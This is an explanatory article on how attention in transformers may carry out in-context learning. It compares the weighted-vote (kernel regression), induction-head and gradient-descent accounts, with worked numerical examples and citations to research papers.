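# How attention weights example labels to answer a query in in-context learning

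## In-context learning and softmax attention

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the term its current sense in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. They typically put between 10 and 100 solved examples of a task into the prompt, added an unsolved one, and let the model continue the text. On many tasks, including translation and question answering, the continuation was a good answer. A footnote in the paper leaves open whether a model learns a new task from such a prompt or recognises a pattern it met in training, and much of the later debate about mechanism concerns this question.

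### A prompt with invented labels

Sentence labelling is about the simplest task that shows the ability. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, study prompts of this kind:

```
The hotel room smelled of damp -> bar
Our guide was patient and funny -> foo
The train left two hours late -> bar
The bread was still warm from the oven -> foo
Nobody answered the phone all week ->
```

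Each of the first four lines is an example, which is an input sentence with its label. The last line contains the query, a new input whose label the model must predict. The correct label is "bar" because the query is a complaint, and in the examples complaints have the label "bar" and compliments have the label "foo".

The model could not have memorised the answer. "Foo" and "bar" are programmers' placeholder words with no settled link to pleasure or annoyance, and swapping the two labels throughout the prompt changes the right answer to the same query from "bar" to "foo". Any fixed association between the query and a label would get one of the two prompts wrong, so the model has to take the pairing of labels with sentiments from the prompt. It may still bring a good deal from training, including the difference between a complaint and a compliment.

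Ordinary labels make it hard to tell whether a model is learning from the examples. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* that a model that sees "positive" and "negative" can rely on what those words mean and ignore which sentence had which label. Invented labels prevent this, and some older models failed when given them. *Label Words are Anchors* (2023) reports that GPT2-XL and GPT-J did about as well as random guessing with labels unrelated to the task, while the larger LLaMA-33B reached 83.0% on sentences from film reviews, with eight examples per label. Size has since become less of a barrier, as Gao and Gao found that even a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters favored the right invented label on average when given twelve examples.

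### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

These models are all transformers, an architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) first tested on machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens* that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. In the models that Gao and Gao studied, "foo" and "bar" are one token each. An example's label token is the token that states its label.

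The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates it through a stack of layers. The running vector at one position in the prompt is called that position's residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis on this fact. What one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

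A layer consists of attention heads, which work in parallel to move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Qwen3-4B, a mid-sized model that will come up often, has 36 layers of 32 heads each, or 1,152 heads in all.

In a transformer, only attention moves information between positions, so whatever the examples contribute to the answer has to reach the end of the prompt through attention. All accounts of in-context learning in these models are therefore partly accounts of attention, though they disagree about what information it carries.

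Attention also works in one direction, so a position can draw on itself and earlier positions but not later ones. The model processes "The hotel room smelled of damp" without access to the label "bar" that follows it. The label token is therefore the earliest position that can hold information about both the sentence and its label.

### Query vectors, keys and values

The model must produce its answer at the final arrow of the prompt. There, a single attention head multiplies the residual stream by a learned matrix to get a query vector, q. It uses two more learned matrices to compute a key vector, kⱼ, and a value vector, vⱼ, from the residual stream at each available position j. The query vector and the keys determine how much weight each position gets when the head copies the values.

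The word "query" has two meanings here. The query is the sentence "Nobody answered the phone all week". A query vector is a list of numbers that one head computes at one position, and every head computes one at every position, including those inside the examples. One of the twelve-example prompts that Gao and Gao print is 149 tokens long, and Qwen3-4B computes more than 170,000 query vectors in a single pass over it. Only the query vectors at the final arrow bear directly on the answer.

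The head first gives each position a score:

sⱼ = (q · kⱼ) / √d

The dot product q · kⱼ multiplies the two vectors component by component and adds up the results, so it is large when they point the same way. Vaswani and colleagues divide it by the square root of d, the number of components, so the divisor is 8 when there are 64 components. They do this because dot products tend to grow with d, and very large scores would make the gradients used in training almost zero.

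A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

and the head mixes the values in those proportions:

output = Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ

A last learned matrix converts this mixture into the form that the head adds to the residual stream at the arrow.

A matching example is one whose input shares with the query the feature that decides the label. In the prompt above, these are the hotel and the train. Suppose a head at the arrow can attend to only five positions, the first token of the prompt and the four label tokens, and the label tokens of the two matching examples score 2 while the other three positions score 0. The exponential of 2 is about 7.39 and that of 0 is 1, so the five exponentials add up to about 17.8. Dividing by this sum gives each matching label token a weight of 0.42 and every other position a weight of 0.06. The matching mass, which is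 the total weight on matching examples or their label tokens, is 0.83. The head's output is mostly the value for "bar", with a small contribution from the value for "foo".

If the matching scores rise from 2 to 4, the matching positions together get 0.97 of the attention weight, and the head comes close to looking up an answer. If the scores fall to 0, every position gets 0.2 and the head takes a plain average. Much of the evidence in later sections concerns where real heads fall between these two extremes.

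Softmax divides each score's exponential by the total of all the exponentials, so the weights sum to 1, and a larger weight on one position leaves less for the rest. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the weights, because they depend only on the differences between scores. A head therefore can't attend to nothing. When no position is relevant to the head, most of the weight often goes to the first position, which then serves as an attention sink. The weights sum to 1 within each head separately, but the outputs of different heads add up in the residual stream, so many heads that each copy a little of "bar" can together push the model's output strongly toward it.

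### What matches, and where attention lands

To answer a query, an attention head has to match the query to an example's input and then copy that example's label. The common shorthand that attention goes to the examples that match the query is convenient, but it doesn't separate these two steps. For instance, a sentence about a late train resembles a sentence about an unanswered phone, but the label "bar" resembles neither. It is therefore useful for the attention weight to fall on the label token, provided that the token's key somehow reflects the sentence before it.

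The key at a label token can reflect the class of its sentence (complaint or compliment) because heads in earlier layers can copy that class into the residual stream there. A head in a later layer then computes its key from the class and its value from the label. At the arrow, the query vector reflects the class of the query, so it matches keys of the same class, and the head copies the corresponding labels. Gao and Gao found this arrangement in three models. These heads match sentences by class, whereas the better-known induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

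Heavy attention on label tokens is weak evidence that a head matches the query to similar examples, since a head that spread its weight evenly over all the labels would show it too. A better test is to compare the attention on the labels of matching examples with the attention on the other labels.

### Margins, ablation and patching

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Gao and Gao judge an answer by its margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the alternative, measured in natural-log units called nats. If the correct label "bar" has a probability of 0.30 and "foo" has 0.04, "bar" is 7.5 times as likely and the margin is about 2 nats. The margin is zero when the two labels are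 equally likely and negative when the wrong label is more likely. The remaining probability of 0.66 belongs to other tokens and does not affect the margin.

For single-token labels, the margin equals the difference between the two labels' logits. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this measure to raw probability because model components contribute to logits roughly additively. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. However, the logit difference also rises when only the wrong answer's logit falls, which can happen when an experiment damages the model indiscriminately.

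A head may attend to a label without affecting the answer, so researchers intervene on the network as well as observing attention weights. In an ablation, they replace a component's output with zero or with its average over many prompts, then measure how much the margin changes. The average is somewhat better because zero has no special meaning inside a network.

Activation patching is more selective. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy an internal activation from one run into the same layer of the other, and measure how far the second answer shifts toward the first. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a prompt asking which city the Colosseum is in leads the model to answer "Rome". When they copied the layer 20 activation at the token "Tower" from a run on an Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum run, the answer changed to "Paris". Both prompts ask for a city, so the patch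 isolates what the model has computed about the landmark.

A patch that changes nothing is harder to interpret. If an answer depends on two components together, restoring either one alone may have no effect even though both matter, as Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with a toy circuit. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) works out, in idealised cases, which interactions researchers miss when they patch one site at a time.

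### Three accounts

In 2023, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth wrote in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* that there was still no consensus about how in-context learning works. Much of the work has centred on three proposals.

According to the aggregation account, the prediction is a sum of the example labels, each weighted by how well its input matches the query. In *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) identify this with kernel regression, a statistical method that averages known outputs, weighted by similarity.

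According to the gradient-descent account, a single pass over the prompt fits a predictor to the examples, as a training step would. The account draws on a construction in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) in which a simplified attention layer reproduces such a step.

According to the task-identification account, the model uses the examples mainly to identify which already learned task to perform. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly describes in-context learning as a way to activate knowledge from pre-training.

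## The view that attention takes a weighted vote over example labels

The aggregation account treats in-context learning as a weighted vote, in which each example votes for its own label. Statisticians had a formula for such weighted averages long before transformers existed, and softmax attention has nearly the same form. This similarity is a large part of the account's appeal, because in-context learning would then need little machinery beyond the weighted average that every attention head already computes.

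### Kernel regression

Nadaraya and Watson each published the formula in 1964. It predicts the output for a new input by averaging the outputs of known cases, with more weight on cases that resemble the new one:

ŷ = Σᵢ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ) / Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

Here x is the new input, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and output of the i-th known case. The kernel K measures how similar two inputs are. Dividing by the sum of the kernel values makes the weights sum to 1. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2σ²), which equals 1 when the two inputs are the same and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how fast it falls.

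Suppose the task is to predict the monthly rent of a 50-square-metre flat from three known flats of 48, 55 and 90 square metres, which rent for 900, 1,000 and 1,700 euros. With a bandwidth of 5, the kernel values are 0.92, 0.61 and practically zero, so the prediction is about 940 euros and the large flat has no influence. With a bandwidth of 50, the large flat's kernel value rises to 0.73 and the prediction to about 1,150 euros, which is more than either flat of similar size costs. A very narrow bandwidth has the opposite problem, because the prediction then depends on a single neighbour.

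The formula also works for labels. Each label becomes a vector with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else, and the weighted average of these vectors gives each label's share of the vote.

Kernel regression keeps all the known cases and uses them for every prediction. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes it as an early precursor of today's attention mechanisms that needs little or no training. In-context learning is similar in that new examples change the model's predictions without changing its weights.

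### The same formula in an attention head

Written out in full, the output of an attention head is

output = Σᵢ vᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

and its terms line up with those of kernel regression:

| Kernel regression | Attention head at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|
| new input x | query vector q |
| input xᵢ of a known case | key kᵢ at the example's label token |
| output yᵢ of that case | value vᵢ at the same token |
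| similarity K(x, xᵢ) | exp(q · kᵢ / √d) |
| sum of all similarities | denominator of the softmax |

For a Gaussian kernel the two formulas are identical under one condition, as *Transformer Meets Twicing* (2025) shows line by line. Expanding the squared distance between the query vector and a key splits the kernel into three factors:

exp(−‖q − k‖² / 2σ²) = exp(−‖q‖² / 2σ²) × exp(−‖k‖² / 2σ²) × exp(q · k / σ²)

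The first factor is the same for every example, so it cancels when the formula divides by the sum. The second factor also cancels if all the keys have the same length, leaving softmax attention with σ² in place of √d. If the keys differ in length, the head still computes a kernel average, but examples with longer keys get extra weight regardless of the query.

A transformer can also do without the condition. *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?* (2023) proves that a softmax attention block can compute Gaussian kernel regression exactly. The construction first maps each data point to a longer vector, chosen so that products between these vectors reproduce squared distances. *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) extends the link between attention and classical kernel methods to learning functions on curved, lower-dimensional sets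 of inputs.

According to *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026), the kernel's bandwidth corresponds to the square root of the softmax temperature, the number that divides the scores before the exponential. A low temperature gives a narrow kernel, so the nearest example dominates the vote. The Gaussian kernel never reaches zero, so every example keeps some weight. Kernels that reach zero at a fixed distance correspond to sparse forms of attention, which give distant examples no weight.

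The most important difference is in how similarity is measured. Nadaraya and Watson's method uses the geometric distance between inputs, whereas *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) points out that attention learns its measure of similarity from the outputs it has to predict. This matters a great deal for text. If the labels depend on sentiment, for example, a model must learn to place "The train left two hours late" and "Nobody answered the phone all week" close together, even though they share almost no words.

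A real head also differs from the textbook formula by summing over every available position, including the attention sink, so the weights on the examples may add up to much less than 1. It averages learned value vectors that later layers still have to turn into logits, whereas kernel regression averages the labels directly.

### Matching Networks

A team at Google DeepMind built the vote into a neural network in 2016, a year before the transformer. Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, wanted a network that could learn a new class from a single labelled example, with no change to its weights. Given a small set of labelled examples and a new input x̂, their model predicts

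ŷ = Σᵢ a(x̂, xᵢ) yᵢ

The weights a come from a softmax over cosine similarities. A neural network turns each input into a vector, called an embedding, and the cosine similarity is the dot product of two embeddings after scaling both to length 1. Because the scaled embeddings all have the same length, the weighted vote is exactly Gaussian kernel regression on them. Vinyals and colleagues noted that the model is related to kernel methods and nearest-neighbour classification. They also described it as an associative memory, in which the new input points to a stored example and retrieves its label.

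The network only has to learn the similarity measure. In each training round, the researchers drew a few classes at random, gave the network some labelled examples of them, and had it label further examples of the same classes. They then adjusted the network's weights to reduce the errors. Because the classes kept changing, the network could not succeed by memorising them and had to learn embeddings that made the vote give correct labels for whichever classes appeared.

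The model worked well on classes it had never seen. One test used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Given one drawing of each of 20 new characters, the model identified further drawings with 93.8% accuracy, compared with 88.0% for the best earlier method in the comparison and 5% for guessing. Matching on raw pixels reached only 26.7%, so most of the success came from the learned embeddings. Vinyals and colleagues warned that the model would fail on tasks very unlike those in training.

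The design is still in use. In *Inspectable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Learning*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin take models that predict a missing column of a table from labelled rows and replace the last layer with an explicit kernel. Each prediction is then a weighted average of the training labels, and a user can see which rows contributed to it.

This shows that a vote over labels can support learning from a handful of examples. It is weaker evidence that language models learn this way, because they were not designed to take such a vote and are trained mostly to predict the next token in ordinary text.

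### A worked vote

Take a prompt with four examples, two labelled A and two labelled B, and a head that attends only to their label tokens:

| Label | Score | Exponential of score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.39 | 0.61 |
| A | 1 | 2.72 | 0.22 |
| B | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| B | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

The exponentials sum to 12.11, and dividing each by this sum gives the weights in the last column. Label A receives 0.83 of the vote and label B 0.17. Doubling all four scores, which is the same as halving the temperature, would raise A's share to 0.97.

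If the two examples labelled A are the ones whose inputs match the query, the matching mass is also 0.83. However, matching mass is calculated without using the labels, so it can differ from vote share. If someone changes the second example's label to B and the head matches on inputs alone, the matching mass stays at 0.83 while A's share of the vote falls to 0.61. An experimenter can therefore use matching mass to test whether a head finds similar inputs, but needs to look at the labels to find out which answer the head supports.

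The number of examples matters as well as their similarity to the query. If there were eleven B examples instead of two, each with a score of 0, B would win narrowly, even though none of them matches the query.

A vote can also be correct when the matching examples receive little of the total attention weight. In the simplest form of Matching Networks, every score lies between −1 and 1. If the one matching example among 20 scores 1 and the other 19 score 0, the match receives a weight of only 0.13. Its label still wins because each of the other labels receives about 0.05. Low attention on the matching examples is therefore compatible with the aggregation account, as long as the remaining weight is not concentrated on one wrong label.

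### Why a language model needs two steps

Matching Networks receives each input already paired with its label. In a prompt, the input and label are separate tokens, so a head in an earlier layer must write information about the input into the label token before a later head can match on that information and copy the label. These two heads cannot be in the same layer, because heads in a layer run in parallel and cannot use each other's output.

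The vote therefore takes one layer of attention, and preparing the keys takes at least one layer before it. This account can be tested, because it implies that a standard transformer with only one layer should be bad at this kind of learning.

### Induction heads as the exact-match case

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues tested that consequence in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), using the simplest form of the mechanism, in which the input is a single token and only an exact match counts. In an induction head, the current token is the query, each earlier occurrence of it is an example's input, and the token after that occurrence is the label to copy.

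In the usual implementation, a head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The induction head then compares the current token with this copied information, so it attends to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. Its kernel is close to 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise.

The opening of the first Harry Potter book, which Olsson and colleagues used as an illustration, shows how the vote can improve or worsen predictions. After several mentions of "the Dursleys", a model with induction heads becomes much better at completing the name. But it does worse on the first "Mrs Potter" than it did before it had induction heads, because both earlier instances of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley" and so support the wrong answer.

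Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by two properties they show on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The first is prefix matching, where the head attends to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token, and the second is copying, where it raises the logits of the tokens it attends to. They score prefix matching by the average attention given to the right tokens, which is in effect matching mass for exact matches. Random sequences are a good test because ordinary knowledge of language doesn't help with them.

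"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" draws its evidence from 34 transformers, examined at many points during training. It measures in-context learning by the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, where loss is the negative log-probability of the actual next token. Early in training, the loss was less than 0.15 nats lower at the 500th token than at the 50th. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, this difference rose to about 0.4 nats, and induction heads appeared in the same period. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

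That timing could be a coincidence, or a common cause could have produced both changes. Olsson and colleagues suggest one such cause, which is that models may be learning at this point to combine heads across layers in general, with induction heads as only one result. So they changed the architecture to make the first of the two steps unnecessary. In the modified models, each key was a mixture of the keys at the current and previous positions, which lets a single layer match on the preceding token. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that moving information into the keys had been the obstacle.

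Olsson and colleagues also removed attention heads one at a time from their small models. In the models without MLPs, almost all of the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. In those with MLPs, induction heads again clearly contributed, but the researchers considered the evidence that they were the main mechanism only suggestive. They did not run ablations on their larger models, of up to 13 billion parameters, and relied on correlation instead.

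Exact matching accounted for only part of an induction head's contribution in one replication. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes replacing the attention scores of heads in a two-layer model with idealised rules. For the previous-token head, always attending to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by ablating the head. For the induction head, attending to exact matches and to the first token recovered about 65%, and adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter unexplained.

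Later work supplied causal evidence from larger pretrained models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) ablated all the induction heads in three models while they predicted synthetic token sequences. Performance fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads made little difference in any of the three.

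None of these experiments involved labelling a new sentence. Olsson and colleagues deliberately defined in-context learning broadly, to include any text that becomes easier to predict as it goes on. Much of that improvement comes from repeated names and phrases, which exact matching is ideal for predicting. In a prompt of example sentences, the query is usually new, so no example matches the whole sentence exactly.

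### From matching tokens to matching classes

Olsson and colleagues conjectured that the same mechanism also works on approximate matches. If earlier layers give similar inputs similar representations, the induction head can match them even when the tokens differ. They illustrated this with a head in their 13-billion-parameter model, using lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3". The labels marked four categories, defined by whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit.

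From the colon, where the model predicts the label, the head put about 65% of its attention on the correct positions. An even spread over the earlier lines would put about 25% there, since the four categories were equally common. After "January bird", for instance, the head attended mostly to the line with "April fish" and little to "grey bird", which shares a word but belongs to another category. The head also scored 0.94 on prefix matching with random tokens, so it counts as an induction head by the strict definition.

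This is close to the mechanism the aggregation account requires, since the head matches inputs by category and attends to the label's position. But it is only one head, which the researchers chose as a striking example, and they did not remove it to see whether the answers changed. More recently, Gao and Gao described the heads that retrieve labels in their sentence prompts as "in effect, induction heads keyed on a class".

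Comparing classes instead of tokens changes only the kernel, but it shifts much of the difficulty to earlier layers. A head can give complaints a high similarity only if those layers have already identified them as complaints, and the aggregation account explains little about how they do so.

### Bayesian prediction as kernel regression

Another argument for the vote is that its prediction can be close to the best possible one, which Han and colleagues have proved for a simplified model of language.

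Han and colleagues assume that a hidden Markov model produces the training text. The model moves at random through hidden states, emitting a random token at each one. Each task has its own starting state. A prompt consists of n examples drawn independently from one task, each followed by a delimiter such as a line break, and then the query. They also assume that the process restarts from some task's starting state after every delimiter, and that text from different tasks differs by more than a certain minimum.

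The ideal predictor for such text is Bayesian. It considers how probable each task is given the prompt, and averages the tasks' predictions accordingly. The theorem states that with many examples this prediction comes close to kernel regression over the example labels, with the kernel

K(x, x′) = vec(Tₓ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ vec(Tₓ′)

Tₓ is a matrix that describes how the tokens of x change the probabilities of the hidden states, and vec lists its entries as one vector. Σ is the covariance of these vectors in the training text. Two inputs are similar under this kernel if they have similar effects on the hidden state, and therefore on what is likely to follow.

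The proof first shows that as examples accumulate, the Bayesian predictor becomes nearly certain of the task, so its answer approaches the correct prediction for that task. It then shows that the average over example labels approaches the same prediction, because over many examples the inverse covariance cancels the spread of the inputs and leaves only the query's matrix. The two procedures therefore reach similar answers, but the theorem can't show which one a transformer uses. The first step of the proof also describes task identification, which is the mechanism that the rival account proposes.

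Han and colleagues give a reason to prefer the kernel version. Working through the whole prompt directly would take a chain of about 2n matrix multiplications, which gets longer with every example, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Kernel regression needs only a representation of each input, which earlier layers can compute in parallel, and then one attention layer. The argument is reasonable, but it compares only two of the many procedures a network might learn.

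The guarantee is also loose. With probability 1 − δ, the largest difference between the two predictions for any token is

η²ε_θ + o(√((1/n) ln(4m/δ)))

where m is the number of possible tokens. The second term shrinks as the number of examples n grows. The first does not. Here ε_θ measures how far the task's text differs from the training text as a whole, and η is an upper limit on the size of the matrices Tₓ. Even with unlimited examples, then, the theorem allows a gap between Bayesian prediction and kernel regression, and the gap can be larger for tasks unlike the training data.

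The second term also matters for prompts of ordinary length. With 50,000 possible tokens, 16 examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.97. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so a bound this large is almost uninformative. With a thousand examples, the square root falls to 0.12. The theorem is best read as a statement about very long prompts, but the successes that the account is meant to explain often involve a dozen examples.

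The 2023 proof also has a smaller gap. The theorem divides by the sum of the kernel values, as kernel regression does, but the proof divides by the number of examples. These divisors are equal only when the kernel values average 1.

### An inner product in place of a softmax

The kernel in the theorem is an inner product, a generalised dot product, while attention takes the exponential of a dot product. If the scores 2, 1, 0 and 0 from the worked vote served directly as kernel values, the weights would be 0.67, 0.33, 0 and 0, and label A would receive the whole vote instead of 0.83 of it. Inner products can also be negative, whereas softmax weights are always positive. If the last score were −1, the weights would be 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and the last example would count against its own label.

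Han and colleagues acknowledge the difference and call their mapping from kernel regression to attention a "loose analogy". Exponentials of dot products are also valid kernels, so a similar theorem for softmax might exist. But the proof relies on the inverse covariance in this particular kernel, so substituting an exponential is not enough to extend it to softmax. The theorem is a reason to expect some kind of weighted sum over labels. The exact equivalence between softmax and the Gaussian kernel is a separate result that does not involve Bayesian prediction.

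*Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the journal version of a paper whose title made a stronger claim, that in-context learning can be explained "as" kernel regression. Both versions report attention patterns in GPT-J that fit this account.

The account explains several facts about prompting. Choosing examples similar to the query improves accuracy, as in kernel regression, where nearby cases give less biased predictions. The format of the labels matters because the answer is an average of the labels shown. Examples from an unusual source reduce accuracy, which fits the first term of the error bound.

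Han and colleagues name two observations that this view doesn't explain. The first is that reordering the examples can change a model's accuracy, although a sum is the same in any order. Order could matter in a transformer because attention runs in one direction, so the keys of later examples can depend on earlier ones, but then the similarity of two inputs is no longer a fixed function of those inputs. The second is that models can tolerate random labels, although a vote over random labels should give nearly random answers. Han and colleagues suggest that models also use linguistic cues in the prompt, which a kernel average over labels leaves out.

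## The view that attention carries out gradient descent

According to the gradient-descent account, a transformer fits a small predictor to the examples and then applies it to the query. This predictor exists only in the model's activations. Kernel regression has no such fitting step and instead averages the known cases anew for each input.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues hypothesized in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* that a transformer trained to predict sequences learns to build a loss function from the data in its prompt and to reduce that loss by gradient descent as the data pass through its layers. On this view, the transformer fits a new predictor to each prompt, while ordinary training changes its own weights slowly, over many prompts. They studied small transformers on simple regression problems and expected the mechanism to explain only part of what larger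 models do.

### One gradient step as a sum over labels

Gradient descent is the usual way to train a neural network. A loss function measures the predictor's errors, and gradient descent moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The learning rate, η, scales the step.

Suppose the predictor is linear, so its output for an input x is w · x, and its loss on N examples is half the mean squared error:

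L(w) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)²

The gradient of this loss is (1/N) Σᵢ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ. If w starts at zero, every prediction is zero and the gradient reduces to −(1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ. One step in the opposite direction gives

w = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ

and the prediction for the query is therefore

ŷ = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_query)

Linear attention, which is attention without the softmax, can compute this exactly. Its output is Σᵢ vᵢ (q · kᵢ), with the raw dot products as weights. The head gives the right result when its query vector is the query's input, each key is an example's input, each value is that example's label, and a final matrix multiplies the sum by η/N.

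Take three examples of the rule "double the input", a query of 4 and a learning rate of 0.5. The weight on each label is then (0.5/3) × 4 × xᵢ:

| Input | Label | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.33 | 5.33 |
| −1 | −2 | −0.67 | 1.33 |

The contributions add up to 8, which is the right answer. (I.e. η = 0.5 happens to be the ideal learning rate for these inputs. Most others would fall short or overshoot.)

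So one gradient step is also a weighted sum of labels, like the vote in the aggregation account. Here, though, the weights sum to 1.33, and one is negative because its input and the query have opposite signs. Softmax weights are positive and sum to 1, so a softmax vote over these three labels could never give more than 4.

The sum in Han and colleagues' proof, with its inverse covariance and division by the number of examples, is also a single step of preconditioned gradient descent, in which a fixed matrix lengthens the step in some directions and shortens it in others. Their theorem, offered in support of kernel regression, therefore supports the view that attention carries out one step of gradient descent equally well.

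### Trained layers compared with the construction

Even if suitable weights exist, training may not produce them, so von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention and compared it with the construction. Each training prompt contained ten noiseless examples of a new random linear rule with ten-dimensional inputs, and training reduced the squared error on the query. For comparison, they set a second layer's weights by hand to perform one gradient step, using the learning rate that worked best over 10,000 tasks.

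On new tasks, the trained and constructed layers had the same loss and made almost the same predictions. Their predictions also changed in nearly the same way when the query changed, so the two had fitted nearly the same linear rule. Two different algorithms could still agree this closely on familiar data, so the weights and the predictions on unfamiliar data were also compared. Once a difference in scale was corrected, the trained weights could be averaged with the constructed ones without increasing the loss. When inputs were drawn from a wider range than in training, both layers got worse by the same amount. Together, these results are unusually direct evidence that this small model carries out gradient descent.

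The match also has a theoretical explanation. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Ahn and colleagues proved in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) that the best such layer performs one preconditioned gradient step. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a similar proof for inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution. It also reports that when each position can attend only to earlier ones, as in most language models, the construction becomes online gradient descent. This method takes in the examples one by one with a step size that doesn't shrink, and it may never reach the best fit.

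Unlike ordinary prompts, the construction puts each input and its label into the same token. When von Oswald and colleagues gave a two-layer model separate tokens for inputs and labels, it learned to match one gradient step, not two. The first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring token just before performance improved, so it was probably joining each input to its label. They could train this model only with softmax attention in the first layer. The gradient-descent account therefore requires the same initial copying as the aggregation account, so evidence of copying doesn't favour either one.

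### Repeated steps and reach

The accounts differ when there is more than one step. In the example above, a learning rate of 0.25 would take w from 0 to 1, giving a prediction of 4 for the query and leaving errors of 1, 2 and −1 on the three labels. A second step uses these errors in place of the labels, which raises w to 1.5 and the prediction to 6. A third step raises the prediction to 7, and further steps bring it closer to 8.

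A stack of linear attention layers can take repeated gradient steps by subtracting the current prediction for each example from its stored label. Each layer then attends to the remaining errors. A vote lacks this correction, because the labels it copies stay the same however well the examples fit together. If a language model used repeated gradient steps, we would expect the information at its label tokens to change gradually from labels into errors.

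Deeper trained models also refined their predictions, but not by plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues found that their two-layer and five-layer models did better than two and five steps of ordinary gradient descent, respectively. The models closely matched a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step to correct for a loss that is much steeper in some directions than in others. For the five-layer model, the researchers had to tune a separate learning rate and correction for each layer, and the simple averaging of weights no longer worked. The behaviour still matches closely, but this is weaker evidence about the algorithm than in the one-layer case because the comparison method has more adjustable parameters.

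The other difference is that a fitted linear rule applies to any input, even one far from all the examples, while a similarity-weighted average can only return a mixture of the example labels. This limit holds for a single softmax head, but pairs of heads can imitate a gradient step. When von Oswald and colleagues put an MLP before the attention layer, the model could fit sine waves by taking a gradient step on the MLP's output. The dot product of two such outputs is itself a kernel, so the fitted rule extends only as far as the learned features remain useful.

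### Softmax layers that classify

Most of this early work concerned linear attention and numerical outputs. Von Oswald and colleagues also tested softmax attention and found that it matched their construction less closely. Language models use softmax attention and choose among discrete tokens, so two later results are closer to their case.

*Softmax ≥ Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) studied a classification task with five classes. Each class had a hidden prototype, a random point on a sphere in five dimensions, and each input belonged to the class with the nearest prototype. Each prompt contained 100 labelled inputs, 20 per class, and a query. The model was a single attention head, with each input and its label in one token.

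They proved that linear attention can again perform one gradient step from zero weights, this time on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. For softmax attention, the corresponding step takes place in the feature space of a Gaussian kernel, where the dot product of two inputs' features equals their kernel similarity. Assuming that all inputs have length 1, the prediction is

ŷ = softmax( c Σᵢ yᵢ aᵢ ), with aᵢ = exp(xᵢ · x_query / σ²) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ · x_query / σ²)

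where yᵢ and σ are the label vector and the bandwidth from kernel regression, and c is a constant. A trained softmax layer came very close to this formula. Over 512 prompts, its loss, its uncertainty and the probability it gave to the correct class were almost equal to those of the best-fitting gradient step.

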